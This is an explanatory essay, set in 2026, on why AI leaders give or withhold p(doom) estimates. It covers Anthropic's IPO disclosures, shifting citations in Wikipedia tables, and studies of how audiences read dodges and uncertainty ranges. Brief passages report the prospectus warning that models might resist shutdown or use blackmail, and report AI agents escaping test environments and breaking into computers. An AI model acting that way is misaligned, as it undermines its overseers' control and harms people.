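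Coxon's warning included a deadline but no probability. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave a probability within hours. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and his personal estimate of the chance as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI systems.

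Coxon made the same distinction in interviews. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction and told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, also supported him. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces the start of Marks's post, where he says he is writing in a personal capacity.

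Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted "more than", which turned Hubinger's minimum into a point estimate. The summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", although Hubinger's figure already allowed for whatever safeguards he expected. On public television, presenter Geoff Bennett mentioned "a roughly 10 percent chance" while discussing Coxon's departure, and the TPT transcript reads as though Coxon had given the number. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, noting that the figure was Hubinger's own, not an official Anthropic estimate.

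### Gaffe or marketing?

The posts came a few weeks before Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to Axios, people mostly saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous communications gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". Those who saw a gaffe had to assume his number would put investors off, while those who saw marketing had to assume it would attract them.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the statements might reflect public relations or marketing pressures as AI companies prepared to list their shares, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. A warning that a product might destroy humanity implies that the product is very powerful. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that talk of existential risk has long helped Anthropic stand out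 as the safety-conscious laboratory, and that this reputation drew Coxon there.

But Coxon had no obvious financial reason to promote the company. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, and that employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. This doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked there, but his post would be a strange way to promote the company, because he wrote that Anthropic didn't know how to control what it was trying to build.

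The planned valuation doesn't show whether the posts frightened or excited investors. At the end of September, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) still reported that Anthropic wanted a valuation of $2 trillion. The company would probably have had to lower that target if the posts had badly frightened investors, and it might have raised the target if they had excited them. Anthropic's revenue was also growing so fast that either effect would be hard to see.

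The AZB reported that Anthropic had not commented on its employees' posts, and CNBC couldn't immediately reach Anthropic or OpenAI for comment, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* By the end of the month, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down together, and Altman and Musk had publicly agreed.

Amodei also gave an interview to CNN's Anderson Cooper, who asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had really been criticizing Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". So8res is Nate Soares, MIRI's president, so he isn't a neutral source.

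Cooper had asked a yes-or-no question, so Amodei didn't strictly refuse to give a p(doom). Still, he had volunteered 25% a year earlier, and few people would call a one-in-four chance of disaster "not all that high". He may have become more hopeful, used the phrase loosely, or chosen softer words because the subject had become so contentious. News reports that month quoted his older estimates instead of a new one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave them as a range of 10 to 25%.

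### What the law restricts before a share sale

Amodei's softer answer came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, a time lawyers call the quiet period, when American companies have to be careful about what they say in public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public until it has publicly filed a registration statement, which for most American companies is a form called an S-1 and includes the prospectus for investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. After the filing, the company can talk to investors, but written offers still have to follow rules about their form and content.

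Google ran into trouble with these rules in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders shortly before its shares went on sale. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview had broken the law.

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026. The public notice, from Anthropic (2026), is only a few sentences long because it relies on Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives only certain basic facts. The process is strictest before the public filing, which came on October 26, and Hubinger posted his estimate about seven weeks before that. Another rule protects some statements that a company makes more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the offering. Hubinger's post didn't mention the offering, so it might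 have qualified even if the SEC had treated him as speaking for the company.

These rules exist mainly to stop companies from exciting buyers before they can read the full facts. Citing a 10% chance of extinction would ordinarily put buyers off. It would look like the promotion the rules are meant to prevent only if the fear-marketing explanation is right.

The prospectus carries a greater legal risk. Investors can sue if it misstates an important fact or misleads by leaving something out, and an honest mistake is usually no defense for the company. A 1995 federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

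To decide whether an uncertain event is important enough to disclose, American courts weigh its probability against its size, following a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Basic v. Levinson*. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and has a 10% chance of losing all of that value, the expected loss is

10% × $2 trillion = $200 billion,

or more than 40 times its revenue in 2025. Any investor would want to know about a risk of that size.

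Extinction is an unusual investment risk because it would make every other investment worthless too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain can therefore ignore the chance that AI kills everyone, unless buying the shares makes it more likely. A smaller disaster that destroys Anthropic but not the supermarket chain matters much more to that choice. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways safety problems could cost shareholders money, such as lawsuits, tighter regulation, delayed products and lost customers.

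A p(doom) is also an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. If Anthropic wrote "we estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe" in its prospectus, investors could ask how it had arrived at 10%, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody has a good answer. If it wrote only that a catastrophe "could" happen while its chief executive was saying 25% on television, investors could argue that it had hidden what management believed.

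A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer that executives not give a number anywhere. This is an inference from how the law works, not a report of what Anthropic's lawyers said.

### How Anthropic's prospectus describes the danger

Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would handle the end of civilization as a risk factor, the standard term for something that might hurt shareholders. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus at the end of September. About 80 of its 261 pages covered risks and 48 described the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, had used 38 of 277 pages for risks.

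In the public version, 93 of 335 pages were about risks. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes the central passage. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems developed and operated without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It considers the danger greatest if people misuse or weaponize the systems, or if the systems copy themselves or act with a lot of autonomy.

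That passage includes a condition but no probability or date. The table compares it with what people at Anthropic had said in public.

| Who and when | Outcome | Deadline | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
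| Amodei, September 2026 | "Things go wrong" | None | "Not all that high" |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | None | Not stated |

The more official Anthropic's statements were, the less they revealed about the size of the risk, but its prospectus does describe specific dangers. Anthropic says that its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep themselves running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to find, and that AI could advance faster than the company can check new models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company calls releasing a model a judgment call and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly.

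Experts disagree about how unusual this is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic's was not an ordinary technology risk, because the company was asking investors to fund a race that it admits could outpace safety. Both can be right, since lawyers have good reason to list anything that might go wrong, but extinction is still an unusual risk to disclose.

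Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, that it treats most alignment problems as routine, and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. Anthropic was also reluctant to quantify its spending on safety. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" without giving a figure, although Anthropic had said earlier that month that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

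OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders couldn't see whether its lawyers had chosen similar words. By the end of September, Altman had signaled that the company wouldn't go ahead with the listing while the safety risks were growing. In a November 2025 blog post, OpenAI had warned that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic and said nobody should deploy them without being able to control them. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025), an account of the post, includes several forecasts about AI's abilities and costs but no probability of catastrophe.

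### Is anyone following legal advice?

None of the people in these case studies has publicly cited legal advice as the reason for withholding a p(doom). Anthropic declined to comment on the leaked draft, which is different from refusing to estimate the risk.

In Amodei's case, the dates are consistent with legal caution. He gave his 25% in September 2025. In early December, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that the company had brought in a law firm to prepare for a possible listing. By the following September, when he gave Cooper the vaguer answer, Anthropic was waiting to file. But Coxon's resignation had just made extinction front-page news, which could explain the change equally well. Any legal restraint also didn't stop Amodei from making other frightening forecasts. KSAT reports that in the same month he warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could be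 capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

Legal caution explains the other executives' refusals less well. Altman first declined to give a number in May 2024, two years before OpenAI filed anything. Google's parent company has had public shareholders since 2004, so the quiet period doesn't apply to Hassabis or Pichai. They are still subject to the ordinary laws against misleading investors, but Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" anyway. Musk has put his p(doom) as high as 20% while running Tesla, another listed company.

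A listed AI company faces a more immediate legal danger if it describes harm that has already happened as something that only might happen. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders continue a lawsuit against Alphabet because the company had kept presenting security failures as a possible risk after Google had discovered a serious one. Whatever its executives think about the risk of extinction, a company whose AI agents have already broken into other people's computers has to be careful about saying in its filings only that they "could" do so.

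### Is there an agreed script?

Coxon's claim that executives "couch their phrasing" is the most direct accusation of message discipline from a former employee. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time" and the "endgame". Those phrases show how urgent they think the situation is, but not how likely they think disaster is. He didn't describe anyone who gave a high p(doom) in private but withheld it in public.

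Anthropic is also an awkward example for him. Its chief executive had said on stage a year earlier that there was a one-in-four chance of disaster, and its head of alignment science confirmed Coxon's main claim within hours and gave a number. A company that strictly controlled what its staff said about extinction would be unlikely to have allowed that seven weeks before filing its prospectus. Marks's disclaimer suggests that employees can say what they think as long as they don't claim to speak for Anthropic.

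Official statements provide better evidence of prepared wording. Mowshowitz describes parts of the prospectus as Anthropic "playing the hits", meaning that it repeats phrases people who follow the company have heard many times. So8res goes further and calls the company's communications "slimy". But repeating approved phrases is normal for any large company and doesn't show that the phrases are insincere.

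Executives have good reasons to prepare. In autumn 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might guarantee the company's loans. She soon took it back, but the White House still publicly rejected the idea. Kantrowitz (2025) concluded in *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward* that so much of the economy now depended on OpenAI that people would examine everything its leaders said. Executives who saw the reaction to a remark about loans may well hesitate to give the odds of human extinction.

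No AI company is known to have told its staff to avoid probabilities, and guidance in some other fields recommends them. Since 2015, for example, a directive has defined likelihood terms for American intelligence analysts as percentages. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. On that scale, Amodei's 25% would make disaster "unlikely", and a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would be "very unlikely". Both phrases are accurate but sound far calmer than the numbers. A press officer would therefore use the words alone to avoid alarm, but add the number to avoid misunderstanding.

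### What it cost to answer

Hubinger's answer brought Anthropic critical attention and damaged trust in the company. Coxon's original post had nearly 150 million views by the time Olson wrote about it for Bloomberg Opinion in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* Olson accused Anthropic of circular logic for building something it believes could kill people on the grounds that somebody worse might build it first. Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on the dangers of AI.

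It is hard to say how much of this was due to the number. Amodei's 25% in 2025 was more than twice Hubinger's minimum and came from the head of the company, yet it drew no comparable reaction. Hubinger named a more horrifying outcome and gave a timeframe for it. He was also backing a colleague who had just resigned in protest, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken out of their test environments. Coxon's post might have spread widely even without a percentage, although Axios said Hubinger's support made it far more explosive.

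Amodei also drew criticism when he avoided the question in his interview with Cooper. So8res used it as evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't live up to their own beliefs. If Amodei had repeated "25%", that would have been the headline, and if he had said "1%", people would have asked what had changed since the previous year. By September 2026, any answer he gave would have drawn criticism. One practical advantage of refusing to give a number from the start is that it avoids this problem.

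AI company leaders may benefit from refusing to give a number, but that doesn't prove it's why they refuse. Hassabis, Altman and Pichai had all avoided giving one before anyone saw what happened to Hubinger. They could still have guessed that a number would cause trouble, because journalists had been putting Christiano's in headlines since 2023. But Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no AI company to protect, also refuse.

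Showing that an executive refused to give a number because of the consequences would require an internal memo or a witness who had heard the executive give one in private. Coxon came closest to being that witness, but he spoke only of "many executives and senior researchers". He said they had expressed fear in private but did not report any percentage.

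## How interviewers and audiences read a refusal

People who have never heard the interviews in which Hassabis and Altman declined to give a number may still have seen both men in Wikipedia's article on p(doom), which has a table of names and percentages. A March 2026 copy of the article lists Hassabis and Altman at greater than 0% and Yudkowsky at greater than 95%. The table omits the fact that Yudkowsky wants people to stop exchanging these numbers.

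Of the other 28 people in the table, only the investor Marc Andreessen, at exactly 0%, clearly contradicts "greater than 0%", even though it looks like a low estimate. Grady Booch, a software engineer listed at about 0%, compared the risk to all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. That could happen, so "greater than 0%" fits both his estimate and Yampolskiy's, which is 99.9% or more.

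### How words become percentages

In June 2025, Wikipedia's table put Altman above 50%, much higher than his later entry, and cited a 2016 CNN article. CNN had quoted his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but left out the words "sort of" and the second half of the sentence, about the great companies people would build first. The Tom's Guide article *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains that the remark still circulates online without its second half, and argues that it was never a forecast.

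By March 2026 Altman's entry had changed to greater than 0%. It was based on his October 2025 comment that the risk is "big enough to take seriously", which suggests something rather higher. He hadn't given a number on either occasion, but anyone comparing the two tables might think he had become far less worried.

Wikipedia's editors have had trouble with other answers too.

| Person | What they said | June 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
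|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | "Most likely" (2015), "big enough to take seriously" (2025) | >50% | >0% | >0% |
| Bengio | About 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Christiano | 46%, 22% and 20% for three outcomes | 50% | 50% | 50%, with a footnote |
| Karnofsky | Little sympathy for odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |

Bengio's 50% was his estimate of the chance of human-level AI within a decade, which was only one step in his calculation. Karnofsky was discussing a scenario in which somebody develops transformative AI very soon and criticizing other people's overconfidence, but the table presents the limits of what he found reasonable as his own p(doom). The footnote for Christiano explains that his outcomes overlap, but it changes "most humans die" to "human extinction".

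Dates can also mislead. The November table gives May 2025 as the date of the 5–50% estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but he made it in May 2011, and May 2025 is when somebody looked up the page.

None of these versions of the table includes Pichai, Nanda, Narayanan or Kapoor, who refuse more firmly than Hassabis. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also leaves out Hassabis and Altman. Averaging such a list gives the average view of people who are willing to answer. That would match the field's average only if the people who refuse had similar views, which nobody can check from the list.

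Axios handled Altman's answer better in its September 2026 guide to p(doom), quoting his words about "unknown waters" without assigning him a percentage. But the article opened by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Hubinger had said more than 10%, so Axios replaced a fairly informative number with the phrase Hassabis uses to avoid giving one.

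### Moving on or asking again

Interviewers have often let a refusal pass. Fridman praised Pichai's answer and didn't ask him to quantify "pretty high". Mowshowitz complained that the hosts of Hard Fork mostly asked Hassabis questions he had presumably answered many times.

Some people object to p(doom) but give a number anyway. Amodei told VandeHei that he hated the term and then said 25%. A commenter on LessWrong says AI safety researchers usually give a number, even if they first complain about the question. The commenter thinks interviewers need to ask for one because many of these researchers seem cheerful and never mention that they expect a disaster. If asked how great the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change.

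A narrower question can also draw out more information than the original one. When a reader asked Christiano how likely a takeover would be if nobody tried to prevent it, he gave a figure that wasn't in his post. In 2024, Dwarkesh Patel mentioned Legg's median estimate of 2028 when he asked Hassabis about the timing of AGI. By Mowshowitz's account, Hassabis tried not to commit but implied that AGI-like systems were on track for 2030.

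Asking someone to react to a colleague's number can skew the answer, because people's estimates tend to drift towards a figure they have just heard. Hinton called 10% not unreasonable when a BBC presenter put Hubinger's estimate to him, but he might have chosen a different number on his own. Mentioning someone else's number also doesn't always get one in return. Fridman told Pichai that his own p(doom) was about 10%, and Pichai still didn't give a number.

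Interviewers could avoid suggesting an answer by asking about thresholds. Hassabis says the risk is "probably non-negligible", so an interviewer could ask whether he would call 1% negligible. If he said yes, listeners would know he thinks the risk is probably above 1%. An interviewer could also ask Altman whether he would run OpenAI differently if the risk were 2% instead of 90%. By answering such questions, speakers could inform the public without giving a precise number.

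If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a valid method for estimating p(doom), an interviewer who insists on a number will get one that the guest made up to be polite. Asking Narayanan what evidence would worry him would be more useful than asking him again for a percentage.

### Shapira's case for asking

Liron Shapira asks almost every guest for a p(doom) on Doom Debates, the show that accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology. In a 2026 LessWrong comment defending the habit, he accepted that if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether 30% or 70% is better would waste a discussion. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and either dispute the question or give a value such as 0.1%, which he considers crazy.

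Shapira thinks the answer may provide only about one bit of information, but an important one. A bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of guests are outside the range, finding out whether a particular guest is one of them provides

−(1/3 × log₂ 1/3 + 2/3 × log₂ 2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

so his estimate is about right. The question would divide AI researchers even more evenly, since 51% of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. That also means a low estimate is a common view in the field, although 0.1% is much further from the median than 5% is.

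Shapira's best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Shapira thought the debate then became much clearer, because the numbers largely explained why the men wanted different policies. If both had said only that the risk was "non-zero", the audience could have been left wondering why they disagreed.

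A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found it frustrating to argue about a carefully defined p(doom). But the argument showed that the two sides mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the world this century, which neither would have learned from the numbers alone.

The LessWrong critic Shapira was replying to counters that two matching percentages can give a false impression of agreement, which vague words at least don't. He would rather ask "Where do you stand on existential risks from AI?", which doesn't suggest that the answer should be a number.

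This objection is strongest when two numbers are close together, and weaker for Tegmark and Ball, whose estimates differ by a factor of at least 900. But different definitions can produce a gap that large, as the critic showed with the people who expect AI to kill nearly everyone and still put their p(doom) near zero. A host therefore has to ask both guests what they mean by doom, which Shapira's show has time for but a two-minute television interview may not.

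Shapira's view of refusals is harder to defend. He groups guests who dispute the question with those who give very low numbers, because both reject his range. Yet Yudkowsky disputes the question and expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so a listener who took his refusal for optimism would be badly wrong.

### Do listeners notice a dodge?

Executives sometimes respond to a p(doom) question by talking about a related topic. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested how often listeners notice this. They made recordings of a mock political debate, changing only the question that came before one speaker's answer about universal health care. Listeners then picked the question he had been asked from a list of four topics, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

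In an online study of 333 people, 88% of those given no special instructions correctly remembered the moderator's question when it was about health care. Only 39% did when it was about illegal drugs, and many of the rest thought it had been about health care. Telling people in advance to watch whether the speakers answered their questions raised the share who remembered the drug question to 69%.

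Another study tested 243 people in a laboratory and added a question about the War on Terror, a topic much further from health care. Listeners also rated, from 1 to 6, how much they liked and trusted the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed.

| Question before the health care answer | Remembered the question | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 82% | 3.46 |
| Illegal drugs | 54% | 3.28 |
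| War on Terror | 70% | 2.75 |

Answering a related question did not detectably lower the speaker's score in the experiment, while changing the subject completely lowered it by 0.71 points. The paper reports an effect size of more than 1 standard deviation for that difference, but its own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.54, a medium-sized effect.

Rogers and Norton also had the speaker answer the right question badly, with pauses and "um"s. The 275 participants rated him 2.78, compared with 3.24 when he smoothly answered the wrong question. People who give an honest p(doom) often sound halting, because they have to mention definitions, deadlines and how much the number might change from day to day. An executive who talks fluently about safety research instead of giving a number may make a better impression.

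Of these cases, Pichai's reply to Fridman is the closest to a dodge that an audience might miss. Fridman asked for a probability, and Pichai mostly explained why humanity would unite against a high one. Altman's "better question" resembles a dodge, but he tells the audience that he is replacing the question. Nanda's "I decline to answer that question" is also an open refusal. The low rating given to the debater who dodged obviously might not apply to Nanda, because he explained his refusal and the debater didn't.

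In a final study of 288 people, Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on screen during the answer, and the share who remembered the question about drugs rose from 39% to 88%. They warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might make dodging easier. In an interview about p(doom), the caption "AI risk" would fit almost any answer, but "How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100?" would help viewers notice that the guest hadn't given a probability.

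### Does silence look like guilt?

People can also notice that a speaker is withholding an answer and think worse of them for it. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on this. In one, people compared two potential dates who had filled in a questionnaire about five kinds of unsavory behavior. One had answered every question, and the other had chosen not to answer two. According to Business Insider's *There's a simple but counterintuitive way*, the questionnaire covered behavior such as fantasizing about doing something terrible to someone, and 79% of people preferred the person who had answered everything.

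Another experiment involved two job applicants. One admitted to having received an F, the worst possible grade, and the other declined to say. The Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016) reports that 89% of participants would hire the applicant who admitted to the F, even though they guessed that the other had the higher grade. PBS explains that participants found the applicant who declined to answer less trustworthy.

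Withholding an answer does more damage than most people realize, a finding John discussed in a 2016 interview with the Harvard Gazette. When participants imagined that they occasionally smoked marijuana and had to answer an employer's question about drugs, 70% chose not to answer, although employers preferred applicants who admitted it. If the same is true of p(doom) questions, Hassabis and Altman may be underestimating how much their refusals harm them.

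But the applicant knows his grade, whereas a person who declines to give a p(doom) may not have a number to hide. John and colleagues found that people harshly judge someone who chooses to hide something. Nanda mentioned "my answer", so listeners could reasonably treat him like the applicant. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no valid number to reveal, and a listener who believes them has no reason to think they are hiding one. Hassabis is in between, because he says nobody knows the number but judges that it is probably non-negligible.

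Listeners also don't always notice silence or hold it against people. In *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin had pairs of people play a game in which one player knew a number and could either reveal it or say nothing. Players with good numbers revealed them and those with worse ones often kept quiet, but the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence. Similarly, in six experiments, shoppers assumed the worst about missing information only when its absence was very obvious and they could compare several products side by side.

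This may explain why a refusal can pass without comment in an interview but look bad in a list. A listener who hears only Hassabis has nobody to compare him with, but a reader who finds his "greater than 0%" a few lines from Amodei's 10–25% can see that the head of another AI company was willing to say more. Participants in the dating and hiring experiments also had two candidates to compare.

Even a suspicious listener would have trouble working out what someone was hiding by refusing to give a p(doom). In theory, though, silence reveals bad news because everyone with better news speaks up. Suppose four executives privately put the risk at 1, 5, 20 and 50%, and each wants the public to think their number is as low as possible. The one at 1% announces it. The public then assumes the other three average about 25%, so the one at 5% announces it too. That leaves an average of 35%, so the one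 at 20% speaks up, and everyone can tell that the last executive has the highest number.

A refusal to give a p(doom) doesn't reliably show that the number is high, even though many people infer that it does. The inference would work only if listeners could check the numbers, which nobody can do with a p(doom). Otherwise, an executive whose p(doom) is 50% could claim 1%. Executives would also have to agree on which numbers are embarrassing, but a very low one would embarrass someone who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction.

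### Ranges keep trust better than words

Hassabis fears that a number would sound too precise. He could give a range instead, and experiments suggest that people would trust him about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They all then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the text.

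| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, a large drop, and trust in the writers by 0.28. A second experiment replicated the drop in trust in the number but not the drop in trust in the writers, so the damage to a speaker's reputation is less certain.

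*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. Adding a range to a statistic slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. A follow-up study found similar results for forecasts, which makes the result more relevant to p(doom).

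In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, some people saw a range half as wide as the original, and others saw one twice as wide. The width had no clear effect on how uncertain they thought the figure was. Listeners might therefore react to "1 to 30%" much as they would to "5 to 15%", and miss that the first speaker claims to know much less.

These experiments don't show what happens when a speaker leaves out the number altogether, because everyone who read a verbal warning also read an estimate. Even the widest range for British unemployment went only about 142,000 people, or 10%, either side of the estimate, whereas a p(doom) range can run from near 0% to near 100%.

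People also understand words for probability differently from the speakers who use them. David Budescu and colleagues studied this with the vocabulary of the UN's climate panel, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In a study published in 2014, they asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought the estimates closer to the official meaning.

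An executive who privately thought the risk was 5% and called extinction "very unlikely" might therefore worry some people more than if they had given the number. "Non-zero" is even harder to interpret, because no official scale gives it an upper limit. In his footnote to "meaningful risk", Christiano did roughly what Budescu's team recommends.

### An experiment on p(doom) itself

To find out how people read a p(doom) refusal, researchers could film one actor in the same interview with different answers. The interviewer would ask for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the actor would say one of the following:

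- "About 1%", "about 10%" or "about 50%".
- "Somewhere between 1 and 30%."
- "It's non-zero."
- "I won't give a number, because nobody has a valid way to work one out," followed by what worries him and what he thinks governments should do.

The experiment needs three different numbers because people might distrust someone who says 50% for being an alarmist rather than for giving a number. Every version would also have to include the reasons and policies. Otherwise a refusal might earn more trust than a bare "10%" only because it came with an explanation.

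Half of the participants would learn that the speaker runs an AI company and half that he is a university researcher, to test whether people are more suspicious of executives who refuse. Half of each group would also see a second speaker who gives a number, since refusing may look worse when someone else answers.

Afterwards, participants would guess the speaker's own p(doom), with "I can't tell" as an option, rate his honesty and competence, and say whether they support a particular safety law. If their guesses after hearing "non-zero" range from 1% to 80%, they learn very little from it. If they mostly guess 2%, it reassures them more than its literal meaning justifies. And if people trust the explained refusal as much as the range but guess a higher number for it, they probably think the speaker is refusing in order to hide bad news.

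The six answers, two jobs and two settings make 24 groups. The researchers would need about 200 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.28 that van der Bles and colleagues found for trust in the writers. That comes to 4,800 people, fewer than the van der Bles team recruited for its five experiments.

Researchers could test whether listeners understand what a real speaker believes, which an actor's script can't show. They could ask a group of AI experts to write down their p(doom)s in confidence, then record each expert answering once in words and once with a range. Each listener would hear only one version and guess the expert's private number. If some experts said they had no number, the researchers could also measure how many listeners believed them.
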